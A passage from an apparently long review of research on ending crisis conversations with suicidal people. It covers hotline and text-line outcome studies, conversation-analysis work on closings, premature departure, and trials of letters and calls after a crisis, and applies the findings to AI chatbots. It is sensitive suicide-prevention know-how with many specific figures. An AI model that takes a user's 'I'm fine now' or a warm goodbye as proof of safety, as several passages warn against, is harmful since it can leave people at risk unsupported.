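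The size of the fall may also be the wrong measure. A caller who goes from 95 to 70 has improved more than one who goes from 20 to 10, but is probably in more danger. In the 2007 study, the best predictor was intent at the end of the call, not how far it had fallen. An agent should therefore ask how strong the person's intent is now, and not treat "better than before" as an answer. Wu and colleagues don't offer a score below which it is safe to end a call.

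Past attempts were a better predictor of which callers would go on to act than any of the changes in the table. Of callers who had never attempted suicide, 8.5% went on to act, compared with 18.6% of those with two or more past attempts. Past attempts predicted better here than general research on risk factors would suggest, perhaps because everyone in the cohort was already in acute danger. Yet counsellors often don't ask about them. In the 2016 study of US callers at imminent risk, Gould and colleagues found that on nearly 40% of calls the counsellor didn't know whether the caller had attempted suicide before.

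Of the 271 callers who survived an attempt, 60% made their first one within a month of the call, and six of the seven deaths also fell within that month. Wu and colleagues recommend following up such callers for at least three months. The 16.8% rate is probably too low for the whole year, because the hotline lost touch with many callers and followed them for less than five months on average. It also comes from young people at very high risk who received repeated calls from counsellors, so it is a poor guide to the rate among everyone who mentions suicide to a chatbot.

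### Feeling helped and being safe

In most surveys, callers are asked whether the call helped, and most say it did. In Gould's interviews, 71.7% said it had helped a lot and 26% said it had helped a little. Only ten people said it had made no difference or made things slightly worse.

The answers are so uniform that the question can't separate people who are safe from people who aren't. In the same interviews, 177 callers said they had had suicidal thoughts since the call. At most ten of them were callers whom the call hadn't helped, so at least 167 became suicidal again after a call that they said had helped. The student's "thanks" in "I'm fine now, thanks" is the same kind of evidence, since she may well mean it and still be in danger.

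The finding that 88.1% of callers said the call had stopped them from killing themselves is also hard to take literally. When interviewers asked how likely they had been to act on their thoughts, 111 callers said not at all likely. But only 44 said the question about being stopped didn't apply because they hadn't been at risk of acting, and only seven said the call hadn't stopped them at all. Allowing for three missing answers, at least 57 callers must have said both that they were not at all likely to act and that the call had stopped them. Some may have been thinking of where their thoughts might have led, and others were perhaps expressing gratitude to the counsellor.

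Text services are closer to a chatbot's situation than phone lines are, and surveys of their users show less positive results. When Gould's group surveyed users of the Lifeline's chat service before and after their conversations (2021), two-thirds of suicidal users said the chat had helped, and nearly half said they were less suicidal at the end. In the group's survey of Crisis Text Line users (2022), nearly 90% of all texters found the conversation helpful, but only about half of the suicidal ones reported being less suicidal. A text service that ended every conversation the user called helpful would end many in which the user was as suicidal as before, or more so.

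Texters with high scores for depression, anxiety or isolation were also more likely than others to say they felt more depressed, overwhelmed or suicidal at the end, so a chatbot can't assume that a supportive conversation has done no harm.

It isn't clear why telephone callers gave so much better ratings. Talking may work better than typing. But the telephone callers were paid $50 to answer an interviewer's questions, while the chat and text users filled in automated surveys, where people may be more candid. Interviews don't always produce near-perfect scores, though. In a study of 155 Veterans Crisis Line users, about 82% told interviewers that the service had helped.

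### Plans, referrals and counsellors' engagement

Gould found that callers with a safety plan or a referral were about as likely to have suicidal thoughts again as callers without one, though both are attractive signs that the work is done because a service can easily record them. About three-quarters of callers remembered making a plan for the period after the call, two-thirds remembered making one for a future crisis, and half had received a referral.

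Safety plans may still be useful. They are meant to help when suicidal thoughts come back, so recurrence is a poor measure of whether they work. The analysis covered suicidal thoughts and not attempts, so it doesn't show whether people with a plan were less likely to act. The estimates are also imprecise. The one for a future-crisis plan is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in the odds of recurrence to a 36% increase. Callers with such a plan were more likely to say that the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves (73.4% against 57.1%), but that measure has the problems described above.

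When deciding whether an intervention is complete, an agent that has made a plan with someone knows what the person can do if the crisis returns, but hardly anything about whether it will. An agent that has only given a referral knows even less. Some research counts referrals and resolutions together. A study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in 2010 counted 84% as having a favourable outcome, which meant either that the call had resolved the problem or that the caller had accepted a referral. The 84% therefore includes callers who had only accepted a referral, which is neither a resolution nor a handover.

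Suicidal thoughts were less likely to recur among callers whose counsellors had engaged with them more. Interviewers asked callers whether the counsellor had listened, empathised and made them feel less alone, and combined the answers into an engagement score. On a simplified four-point version of the score, each one-point increase was associated with 24% lower odds of recurrence, so the odds at the top of the scale were less than half those at the bottom. Scores for solving problems together and for attending to safety showed the same pattern.

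The safety score included whether the counsellor had helped the caller identify things to do to stay safe. So callers who felt that a counsellor had worked on their safety with them had fewer recurrences, while those who only remembered having a plan did not. Perhaps how the two people make the plan matters more than whether it exists. If so, a complete safety plan that a chatbot produces in one message may help less than one it works out with the user.

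Callers' later state may instead have influenced how they rated their counsellors. They gave the ratings in the same interview in which they reported their suicidal thoughts, and someone who has had a good fortnight may remember the counsellor more warmly. The scores were also very high, averaging nearly 14 out of 15 for engagement, so the analysis compares excellent ratings with good ones. Engagement is worth aiming for, but an agent can't use it as proof that a user is safe. The agent would have to judge its own warmth or ask the user, who is likely to answer politely.

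### The helper's own judgement

Gould and colleagues studied 491 imminent-risk calls from 2012. Counsellors judged that the risk had fallen enough to make a rescue unnecessary on 47% of the calls with an engaged caller, but on 19% of those with low engagement. The counsellors also rated the engagement, and nobody contacted the callers later to check either judgement.

On 10 of the 99 calls with an attempt already in progress, the counsellor concluded that no emergency service was needed. Some of those judgements were probably correct, since people do stop or change their minds. But a mistake would be most dangerous on these calls, and the study can't show which judgements were correct.

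In one group of 53 calls, nearly all the callers had expressed an intent to die, but the counsellors answered "don't know" to most of the other questions about the callers' state of mind. These callers were the least engaged and the most likely to have an attempt in progress. An agent that adds up the warning signs it has heard could give such a person a low risk score because they said so little. It should treat missing answers as a reason to continue the intervention.

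The forms also include 11 calls on which the counsellor neither reported that the risk had fallen enough nor recorded any of the listed interventions. These counsellors may have done something that wasn't on the list. If they didn't, the calls fit the definition of premature closure.

Counsellors who spent more hours a week on the phones were more likely to report that the risk had fallen. They may have been better at helping, but Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out that very experienced counsellors sometimes become too comfortable with suicide risk. An AI agent that has handled thousands of these conversations and grades its own results would have the same problem, and nothing would correct it.

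Independent listeners avoid part of this difficulty. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes an Australian study in which two raters listened to 100 taped calls to a children's helpline. Suicidal thoughts and imminent risk fell during the calls, but 14% of the callers were still suicidal at the end. In Mishara's monitoring of US crisis lines, counsellors hadn't asked about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls. The researchers twice had to start an emergency rescue themselves because the counsellor hadn't, and a service that relied on its counsellors' reports would have missed both cases.

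### How much of the improvement comes from the call

People tend to ring a crisis line when they feel at their worst, and because severe suicidal desire can pass within an hour or two, many would feel somewhat better in that time even if they hadn't called. A study that measures callers only before and after a call therefore can't show how much of the improvement is due to the counsellor. That would require a comparison group of suicidal people whose calls went unanswered, which no ethical crisis line would create.

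Researchers have instead compared different kinds of help. The best example is a 2013 trial of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a course in talking with suicidal people. Lifeline centres received the training in stages, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Monitors listened silently to 1,507 calls and rated how the callers changed. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, the odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 74% higher with an ASIST-trained counsellor. Callers who spoke to these counsellors also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful, by smaller margins.

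This is good evidence that what a counsellor does affects how suicidal a caller is at the end of a call. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) links the improvement to longer calls and to talking about reasons for living, doubts about dying, and friends or family who could help. The trained counsellors were no more likely than the others to build rapport or show empathy, so warmth alone can't explain the results.

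The trained counsellors also assessed suicide risk no more thoroughly than the others, and both groups too often skipped the assessment. The trained counsellors' callers ended up less suicidal, but the counsellors had no better basis for knowing which callers were safe. Similarly, training a chatbot to calm people down might succeed without making it any better at deciding when to stop. Because the monitors rated callers only during the call, the trial did not measure whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

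Few other studies are as strong. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis-line effectiveness published between 1990 and 2018. Only two were randomised trials, and 80% had a high risk of bias. Many left out the callers at greatest risk. The evidence had changed little by 2026, when *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults. Studies of telephone and text lines in several countries consistently reported reductions in distress or suicidal thoughts, but mostly over the short term. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) likewise found less suicidal thinking after chats with a Dutch helpline.

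One service in Spahn and colleagues' review, a moderated online forum for suicidal people, did much worse. Of 106 people surveyed, 53% reported no change, 35% felt better and 12% felt worse. Having a supportive, moderated place to write about suicide doesn't reliably make people less suicidal.

The 2007 study has no later information on 705 of its 1,085 callers. The true rate of recurrence could therefore be anywhere from about 15%, if none of them became suicidal again, to about 80%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the 43.2% depends on the missing callers resembling the others. In Beijing, the callers whom the hotline couldn't reach were more likely than those it reached to have reported high suicidal intent at the start of the call.

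The 2025 study also left out some of the people in most danger. Counsellors didn't invite callers who needed emergency services, and they may have hesitated to invite others who were very distressed. Of the 620 eligible callers selected for an interview, 141 couldn't be reached and 42 declined. Interviews also exclude callers who have died. The Beijing hotline checked for these deaths by asking the relatives of callers it couldn't reach. A chatbot that uses only returning users to judge whether it was right to end an intervention will also miss some of the people in most danger.

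Suicide counts for a whole population don't depend on which callers agree to an interview. A study by Patel, Liu and Jena compares suicides among young Americans after the 988 number launched in July 2022 with the number expected from earlier trends. AJMC (2026) describes the study as early, population-level evidence. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides* reports 35,529 deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected. Among people aged 15 to 34, suicides were 18.2% below expectations in the ten states where answered calls had risen most, and 10.6% below in the ten where they had risen least.

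The researchers saw no similar change in England, and a smaller one among Americans over 65, who are less likely to use the line. ScienceAlert's *The 988 Hotline Is Saving Thousands of Lives, US Study Suggests* notes that they can't be certain 988 was the sole cause. Even the states with the smallest rise in calls had far fewer suicides than expected, so something else may also have been lowering the number. If the line did save these lives, the credit belongs to the whole service, including the mobile teams and local care that counsellors can connect callers to.

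## How crisis conversations end

Surveys and interviews record how people feel after a crisis conversation. Researchers have used transcripts and service records to find out how the conversation ended and who ended it.

*Opening up Closings* (1973), by the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, is the classic account of how people end everyday conversations. It starts with the problem that taking turns never ends a conversation by itself, because whenever one speaker finishes, it becomes someone else's turn. Someone who just stops talking hasn't closed the conversation, because the other person hears a silence and may take it for anger or brusqueness.

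An exchange of goodbyes solves part of the problem of ending a conversation. One person proposes stopping by saying goodbye, and the other shows that they have understood and agree by saying it back. But a goodbye can't come at any point, because people often hold back what they want to say until it fits with something the other person has said, and they may never get that chance. Schegloff and Sacks mention a group of engineering students who met their dean to air complaints but didn't raise any. One of them explained afterwards that "the conversation never got around to that".

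People therefore use a *preclosing*, a turn that offers to end the conversation but leaves the other person room to raise something more. In everyday speech it may be just "Well..." or "OK" at the end of a topic. The other person can answer "OK", and both then say goodbye, or can bring up something new without seeming to change the subject. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible preclosing comes on page 20. Schegloff and Sacks count the long continuation in its favour, because a preclosing is partly meant to let in more talk.

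Other ways of closing give the other person less chance to keep talking. "I gotta go" can interrupt a topic and doesn't invite anything further. At the right moment, "Why don't you lie down and take a nap?" is an offer to end the call, though it's phrased as a question. A comforting saying can also close a topic. In one of the recorded calls, a woman remarks that things always work out for the best, her friend agrees, and a few words later they say goodnight.

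Chatbots give a lot of advice and reassurance, and in simulated crises some stop inviting the user to say more. A user who reads "Be gentle with yourself tonight, and remember you're not alone" could easily conclude that the chatbot has finished with the subject, even though it hasn't said goodbye.

The algebra student's "I'm fine now, thanks. Can we do question 6?" closes one topic and opens another in a single message, so neither side gets a free turn in between. Schegloff and Sacks observe that closing a topic at the wrong point can seem like embarrassment or avoidance. For her to have a free turn, the chatbot has to create one, perhaps by writing, "Yes, let's do it. Is there anything about tonight we haven't talked about?"

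### When the client doesn't say that the help is enough

On a helpline, the person who asked for help normally starts to end the conversation, because only that person can say whether the help was enough. *Counseling online and over the phone* (Stommel and te Molder, 2015) compared telephone calls and chats at a Dutch information service on alcohol and drugs. Callers overwhelmingly began the closing by acknowledging the advice. Chat clients often wrote only "okay" or nothing, which left the counsellor with no obvious way to end the chat.

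*Automating question-answer sequences to improve text-based virtual agents* (te Molder, Sools and van Gemert-Pijnen, 2016) lists three ways counsellors then tried to elicit the missing signal. They asked about the client's next step ("Does that give you something to work with?"), prompted an acknowledgement directly ("I hope you know enough now"), or offered to take another question ("Do you have any other questions?"). None of these works reliably in chat, where clients find it easier to resist than callers do. A client who doesn't answer may be resisting the advice, typing, or doing something else.

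Suppose a man has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts after losing his job, and has agreed to spend the night at his brother's. The chatbot asks, "Before we stop, is there anything you were hoping to talk about that we haven't got to?" He replies that his brother leaves for work at five and he dreads the hours after that. They extend the safety plan to cover those hours, he thanks the chatbot, and they say goodbye. If the chatbot had instead written "I hope that gives you something to work with", he might have typed "ok" and put down his phone, and the chatbot couldn't have told whether he was satisfied, discouraged or getting ready to leave.

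Bringing out the man's worry about the morning is the best thing a preclosing can do in a protective intervention, though an information service might see that worry as a delay to the closing.

*The risk of metacommunication to manage interactional trouble in online chat counseling* (Jager and Stommel, 2017) describes more painful failures in chats from the same Dutch service and from a general helpline. A 17-year-old girl wanted someone to come and deal with her father, who was addicted to cannabis and aggressive. The counsellor gave her other advice instead, then asked whether it helped and whether she could work with it. She thanked the counsellor, apologised and said it didn't help at all. The counsellor pointed out how many tips she had been given and asked what she had expected. They never said goodbye. In another chat, a counsellor asked a 19-year-old who was worried about his drinking,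 "Can you work with this?" He responded by asking whether the counsellor wanted to cut him off.

A third chat broke down because two messages crossed. A woman asked for help because her boyfriend was having a frightening reaction to drugs. The counsellor asked whether he was panicking too, then sent a list of 12 pieces of advice. The woman's "No" arrived two seconds after the list. It answered the earlier question, but the counsellor didn't realise this and later asked what she meant. She didn't reply, and the chat ended less than two minutes later.

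Jager and Stommel found some kind of trouble in 106 of 545 chats. In 60 of these, the client disengaged without the counsellor discussing what was going wrong. The researchers suggest that trouble makes clients more likely to leave. But they had used silences and one-sided endings to identify the troubled chats, so those 60 chats are weak evidence for this.

A smooth ending can be misleading. A 36-year-old woman wanted to separate from her verbally aggressive husband but couldn't afford to. After 44 minutes, the counsellor said that they had run over time and that she felt she hadn't really been able to help. The client quickly wrote back that it had helped, that it was already great to talk, and that the service was doing a good job. They closed warmly, although the client had never accepted the counsellor's advice to leave the house. Jager and Stommel found that this kind of apology tends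 to prompt an acknowledgement and then an agreed closing. A chatbot that apologises for not doing more may get the same reassurances, and it should give them very little weight.

An open question about what the person has gained may be more informative. *What are you taking away with you?* (Thell and Peräkylä, 2018) examines a Swedish radio programme on which a psychologist talks with one caller about a personal problem. Towards the end, the psychologist often asks what the caller will take from the conversation. This leaves the judgement to the caller and also lets the psychologist check what the caller has understood. A crisis helper could similarly ask, "What will you do if the thoughts come back tonight?", a question that "ok" would not answer.

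The radio conversations probably end more tidily than crisis line calls would. Producers cut each one from as much as an hour to about 25 minutes, and both they and the psychologist seemed to understand that it should end more or less happily. People asked to name a gain will usually find one, so the helper should listen for a specific plan rather than a positive tone.

### Abrupt endings at Shout

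Helpers also cut conversations short. Mental Health Innovations, the charity behind the UK text line Shout, reports that one of users' most common complaints is that the volunteer closed the conversation abruptly. One texter said Shout had "closed my case very quickly because I was away from my phone" for about 20 minutes. The charity used machine learning to look for patterns in the conversations that prompted these complaints.

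Because demand is high, a Shout conversation typically lasts 45 to 60 minutes, and after a few minutes without a reply, volunteers check whether the texter wants to continue. People who are used to texting friends on and off all day may not expect either limit. In many of the conversations that drew complaints, the volunteer had disclosed the time limit only shortly before closing, sometimes after several check-in messages. A texter who was saving the hardest subject for later would have learned of the limit too late to raise it.

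Shout now encourages volunteers to state the time limit at the start and explain that they will close the conversation after a period of inactivity. Texters can then decide what to bring up while there is still time to discuss it.

The other pattern involved links to websites, apps and other services. Texters often praise useful resources, but some volunteers pressed links on people who didn't want them, or used the links to get out of a difficult conversation. Some said they would leave the texter to explore the links, then ended the conversation. This happened even though Shout's guidelines already told volunteers to check how the texter was feeling after sharing resources and before closing. The charity responded with a month of videos and workshops on letting texters choose their support and on ending conversations warmly and together with the texter. The analysis covers conversations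 that people complained about, so it can't show how common these endings are across the service.

An AI agent could easily get into the habit of answering almost any disclosure with a list of hotlines, because that reply is quick and defensible. But the list is only a referral, and the person may take it as a dismissal. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026), based on interviews with young adults who had had suicidal thoughts, reports that they disliked generic and impersonal exchanges with human counsellors.

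Similar endings occur in online suicide-prevention chats after which the person's risk score had not improved. According to *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes* (2024), the most common situation in these chats was a premature ending, in which the counsellor typically redirected the person to a doctor, another helpline or emergency services. In other chats, the counsellor replied slowly because they were handling several conversations at once, or sent standard lists of options and websites. The redirection may not have caused the poor result, since a counsellor who sees that a chat isn't helping has good reason to suggest another service, and emergency services may be the right choice for someone in immediate danger.

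Services also differ widely in how they treat silence. Shout's volunteers check in after a few minutes. The German youth service krisenchat, described in *Predicting Satisfaction With Chat-Counseling at a 24/7 Chat Hotline for the Youth* (2025), assumes a consultation has ended only after at least four months of inactivity, and then anonymises the chat. Neither limit seems to come from evidence about how long a safe person stays quiet. A chatbot has little reason to copy the shorter limit because, unlike Shout, it doesn't have to free volunteers for the next texter.

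### Leaving without a goodbye

The person in crisis often ends the conversation without warning. *Premature departure* means leaving a text conversation before any clear ending. *Detecting premature departure in online text-based counseling using logic-based pattern matching* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find such departures automatically at Open Up, a free, text-based counselling service for young people in Hong Kong.

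The researchers used 80% of 575 sessions labelled by human coders to develop explicit rules that look for patterns in a session's text, and kept the rest for testing. Such a rule might check whether the user's last few messages include a goodbye or a reason for leaving. On the test sessions, the rules achieved an F1 score of 92%. This score is high only when a method catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The test set had only about 115 sessions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the rules clearly agreed well with the human coders.

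Xu and colleagues then applied the rules to all 34,821 sessions and classified 15,150 (43.5%) as premature departures. At that rate, a service can't assume that a conversation will end with an agreed goodbye.

Users who left prematurely rated their sessions as less helpful and less effective at reducing distress. But only 4.0% of them filled in the survey, compared with 15.2% of users who completed their sessions. Premature departures made up 43.5% of sessions but, at these response rates, only about 17% of survey replies. The service's average ratings therefore come mostly from people who stayed to the end, and are probably higher than they would be if everyone had replied.

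Xu and colleagues suggest that a premature departure may be a sign of dissatisfaction or heightened risk. It may also mean that a parent walked in. In later Open Up records of 26,910 people's first sessions, about 38% of those who left prematurely contacted the service again within a year, compared with 31% of those who completed the session. This makes it hard to interpret every premature departure as a rejection. Some of those who left early may have returned to finish an interrupted conversation, and others because they were still in trouble.

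The method could be adapted for chatbots, but its rules would need to change. People probably often leave chatbot conversations without saying goodbye, whatever the topic, so a missing goodbye would mean less than it does at Open Up. A more useful rule might flag conversations in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then didn't answer a direct question about safety.

### People who keep coming back

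Services can also err by continuing too long. Open Up's records include 29,400 people whose first contact was between October 2018 and July 2021. Of the 26,910 who could be included in a comparison, 9,286 (34.5%) used the service more than once within a year. Researchers sorted these repeat users by how many contacts they made, on how many days, and over how long a period, and found three groups. The table gives the median pattern for each.

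| Group | People | Days with contact | Time from first to last contact | Share of repeat users' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 6,002 | 2 | 3 days | 36% |
| Intermittent | 3,214 | 3 | 234 days | 45% |
| Persistent-intensive | 70 | 83 | 354 days | 19% |

Most people who come back are therefore not dependent on the service. The episodic users typically came back within a few days and then stopped, which would be expected if a single crisis took more than one conversation. The intermittent users returned months later, perhaps when problems with exams, work or money recurred. An agent that treated a second contact as overuse would turn both groups away when they needed help.

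The 70 persistent-intensive users were about one in 380 of the people compared, but they accounted for 14.5% of all sessions. Their first sessions lasted 81 minutes on average, against 55 for people who came only once. This heavy use may have made other people wait longer. Constant availability may also have harmed the heavy users, if it encouraged them to rely on a crisis service for problems that needed longer-term care.

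In their first sessions, 12 of the 70 heavy users (17%) were classed as being at high or crisis-level risk, compared with about 8% of episodic users. Twelve people is a small number, but the finding doesn't support cutting heavy users off, and it would be dangerous to conclude that they aren't really in crisis. The researchers instead propose scheduled sessions with the same counsellor, goals for each session, firmer time limits and referral to longer-term services. They didn't test whether these measures work.

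A chatbot has no queue, so one person's nightly conversations don't keep anyone else waiting. But a queue also pushes staff at a human service to notice when the same person keeps coming back. Without that pressure, someone could talk to a chatbot about the same despair every night for a year without anybody asking whether it was helping. An agent that remembers earlier conversations could ask, and could help the person find longer-term care before it reduces its own support.

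### Conversation length

Services can easily measure how long a conversation lasts, but length alone may not show whether it ended too early or too late, since length can also vary with the volunteer's location. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Potts and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 4.6 million landline calls to Samaritans, a UK listening service that sends each call to the next available volunteer, wherever that volunteer is. The average call lasted about 16 minutes. Calls from Northern Ireland averaged 692 seconds when a volunteer there answered, but 883 seconds when a volunteer in Scotland did.

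Since callers didn't choose where their calls went, how much help they needed is unlikely to be the only reason for a difference of more than three minutes. The study doesn't explain the difference or measure whether the longer calls went better.

There is some evidence that session length is linked to benefit. Sindahl and van Dolen studied users under 23 of a text-based child helpline. Medical Xpress' *What features make text-based counseling effective?* (2020) reports that the counselling's impact was associated with how long the session lasted, how long the counsellor's messages were and how quickly the counsellor replied. But young people who feel that a session is helping may stay longer, so this doesn't show that keeping someone talking would help them.

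Time limits are especially hard to transfer to AI. People who used Open Up only once exchanged an average of 38 messages in 55 minutes. A chatbot that answers within seconds could exchange that many much faster, leaving the person less time to think or calm down. A stopping rule based on either minutes or messages would therefore work differently for a chatbot than for a counsellor.

### Judging safety from a transcript

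A text conversation leaves a complete written record, so a service might hope to judge from the ending whether the person was all right. Christodoulidou's *Consultee satisfaction in ending chats of an e-counseling service* assesses whether users of a Cypriot youth service were satisfied by looking at how they express appreciation as chats close. This avoids relying on the few people who answer surveys. But appreciation may not show satisfaction, since the woman who consoled her Dutch counsellor expressed plenty of it in response to an apology.

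Software can track a person's mood through the whole conversation. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* (2025) used GPT-4 to label the sentiment of each message that help-seekers sent to Open Up. Labels like these could show a service whether someone's mood lifted before or after the counsellor began to end the conversation. They can't distinguish a sincere "I'm fine now" from a false one, because the words are the same.

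*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016) had full transcripts from a crisis text service, but judged which conversations had gone well by texters' answers to a follow-up question about whether they now felt better, the same or worse. Even "better" describes a feeling, and many crisis callers who felt helped became suicidal again within weeks.

A reviewer can check from a transcript who ended the conversation, whether the other person agreed, and whether the helper asked about suicide again and gave the person a chance to raise anything else. These are worth auditing in an AI agent because the agent controls most of them. Confirming that the person was safe usually requires information from outside the conversation, such as word from a friend or a crisis team's arrival. An agent should therefore record how a conversation ended separately from what anyone has confirmed about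 the person's safety, and leave the safety entry blank if all it has is a warm goodbye.

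## Trials of contact after the crisis

When a conversation ends without anyone knowing whether the person is safe, the helper can contact them later. That contact may give the helper new information about the danger. It may also make another attempt less likely, even if the person never replies. For more than four decades, researchers have tested whether such contact reduces suicidal behaviour, mostly among patients leaving hospital. If it does, follow-up contact is part of the help, so the intervention is not complete when the conversation ends.

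In the main trials, people wrote the letters and made the calls, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot's messages.

### Letters and postcards

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom reported the best-known trial in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001). They randomly assigned 843 people to receive short letters or no further contact. All had been in hospital for depression or suicidal thoughts and had then refused or dropped out of further treatment. The letters came monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and then every three months for four more years. In them, the staff wrote that they hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear from the person, and they asked for nothing.

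After two years, 1.8% of the people who got letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of the others. After five years, the gap had narrowed to 3.9% against 4.6%, even though the letters had continued, and it later disappeared. Suicide is so rare that most trials are too small to detect an effect on deaths, so very few have found one. Its rarity also makes this result fragile, since the difference at two years amounts to about seven deaths.

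Trials of postcards have had mixed results. In Australia, Carter and colleagues (2005), in *Postcards from the EDge*, randomised 772 people whom a hospital had treated for self-harm and sent half of them eight postcards over a year. About as many people harmed themselves again with the postcards (15.1%) as without them (17.3%). In a trial of 2,300 patients in Tehran, postcards reduced the risk of another attempt by 42%, according to Ghanbari, Malakouti and colleagues' *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* (2015), though the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 63%. Postcards may help more where patients get little other aftercare, but neither trial tested this.

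### Phone calls after a hospital visit

A French trial by Vaiva and colleagues (2006) enrolled 605 people discharged from 13 emergency departments after a suicide attempt. It randomly assigned them to a phone call after one month, a call after three months, or usual care. Over 13 months, the three groups did not differ significantly in further attempts or deaths.

Among people the callers reached at one month, 12% attempted suicide again, compared with 22% of those in usual care, but this difference may not be due to the calls. The callers reached only 107 of the 147 people assigned to that call, and people who answer the phone may already be doing better than people who don't. The usual-care group includes both kinds of people. Random assignment makes whole groups comparable, but they are no longer comparable once researchers select only the people who answered. A chatbot company would make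 the same mistake if it compared users who replied to a check-in with users who never got one.

More sustained contact did better in a randomised trial of 1,867 people who had attempted suicide in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Besides usual care, half received an information session and then regular calls or visits over 18 months. Fleischmann and colleagues (2008) reported that 0.2% of this group died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received only usual care. The trial can't separate the effect of the session from that of the contact.

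*Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) describes ED-SAFE, a large American study of follow-up calls. The study compared three successive groups of patients at eight emergency departments and was not randomised. All 1,376 patients had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the previous week. The first group received usual care. The second arrived after the departments had started screening every patient for suicide risk. For the third, the departments were also supposed to provide a further risk assessment and a safety plan, and advisers offered up to seven calls of 10 to 20 minutes over the following year.

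In the year after their visit, 22.9% of the first group attempted suicide, compared with 21.5% of the second, which received screening alone, and 18.3% of the third, which received the full package. Screening alone made little difference, while the full package prevented an attempt by roughly one person in 22. Because the groups came one after another, some other change between 2010 and 2013 could explain part of the drop. Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients and knew of no major change in their care. The evidence that fewer people attempted suicide was borderline, and reached statistical significance only after those adjustments.

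It's also unclear which part of the package helped. Only 37% of the patients who completed the first call said they had received a written safety plan, and 39% of the whole group never completed a call. The advisers left voicemails for people who didn't pick up, and sent a personal letter expressing concern if they couldn't complete a call. Miller and colleagues suggest that these messages may have helped on their own, which would fit the results of Motto and Bostrom's letters.

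### Safety plans with follow-up calls

Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared 1,186 suicidal patients at five emergency departments for US veterans with 454 at four similar departments. The larger group made a safety plan with a clinician and then received at least two follow-up calls. Over six months, 3.0% of this group engaged in suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the patients in usual care, and its odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment were twice as high. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) calls this a randomised trial, but nobody assigned the patients or the hospitals at random, so differences between the hospitals may explain some of the effect.

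*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial that recruited 800 people in two US jails who, in the past month, had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. The analysis covers the 655 who were released into the community. One group made a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who then tried to call them at least four times over six months. People in both groups were monitored for a year and referred to emergency care if necessary.

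The people with a plan and calls had 55% fewer suicide attempts than the comparison group and 42% fewer suicide events, a measure that combines attempts, preparations, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths. Yet the time to a first event was about the same in both groups, and so was the share of people who had no event (45% with the plan and calls, 47% without). The difference came from people with many events. In the comparison group, 27 people had ten or more events, compared with 12 in the other group.

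Other studies show a similar pattern, in which contact reduces the number of attempts by more than it reduces the number of people who make one:

| Study | People with another attempt, without and with follow-up | Reduction in total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Australian postcards (randomised) | 17.3% and 15.1% | 45% |
| Miller and colleagues (not randomised) | 22.9% and 18.3% | 30% |
| Weinstock and colleagues (randomised) | 38.0% and 34.2% | 55% |

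The postcard figures count all hospital-treated repeats of self-harm, whether or not the person meant to die. A few people with very many attempts can also sway the totals, though Weinstock and colleagues got similar results when they capped extreme values.

An agent should therefore not expect a follow-up message to prevent the next crisis. The message may do more to keep one recurrence from becoming several. If so, the agent would be wrong to decide that the follow-up has failed and cancel the remaining contacts because the person has become suicidal again.

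### What the pooled evidence adds

Milner and colleagues (2015) combined trials of letters, cards and calls, and found that contact did not significantly reduce the share of people who harmed themselves again, but cut the number of episodes per person by about a third. There were too few deaths to tell whether it prevented suicide.

More recent summaries still differ on whether contact reduces deaths. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* (2026) reports that caring contacts (brief supportive messages sent at intervals) reduce both suicides and attempts, but describes the effect on attempts as the most consistent. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* (2026) reports some evidence of fewer self-reported attempts after a year, but calls the findings on deaths and hospital visits mixed.

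*Safety Planning for Youth* cites a pooled relative risk of 0.57, which means 43% less suicidal behaviour among adults who made a safety plan. Some of the interventions behind this figure included follow-up calls, so it doesn't show what a plan achieves without them. A cluster-randomised trial at eight emergency departments suggests that the plan does matter. When staff there screened more patients and made more safety plans, suicides and suicide-related visits fell by 43%.

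The evidence supports usually continuing a protective intervention after the conversation ends, at least for people who have recently attempted suicide or come close to it. The evidence is much weaker for someone like the algebra student, who has mentioned suicidal thoughts once and has never been to hospital for them. The benefit for her is probably smaller, but a single message the next day is also a smaller burden.

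### Why a referral isn't a handover

Referring the person to someone else doesn't reliably replace follow-up. In the 2007 hotline study, only 35% of suicidal callers given a new mental health referral had kept or made an appointment two to four weeks later.

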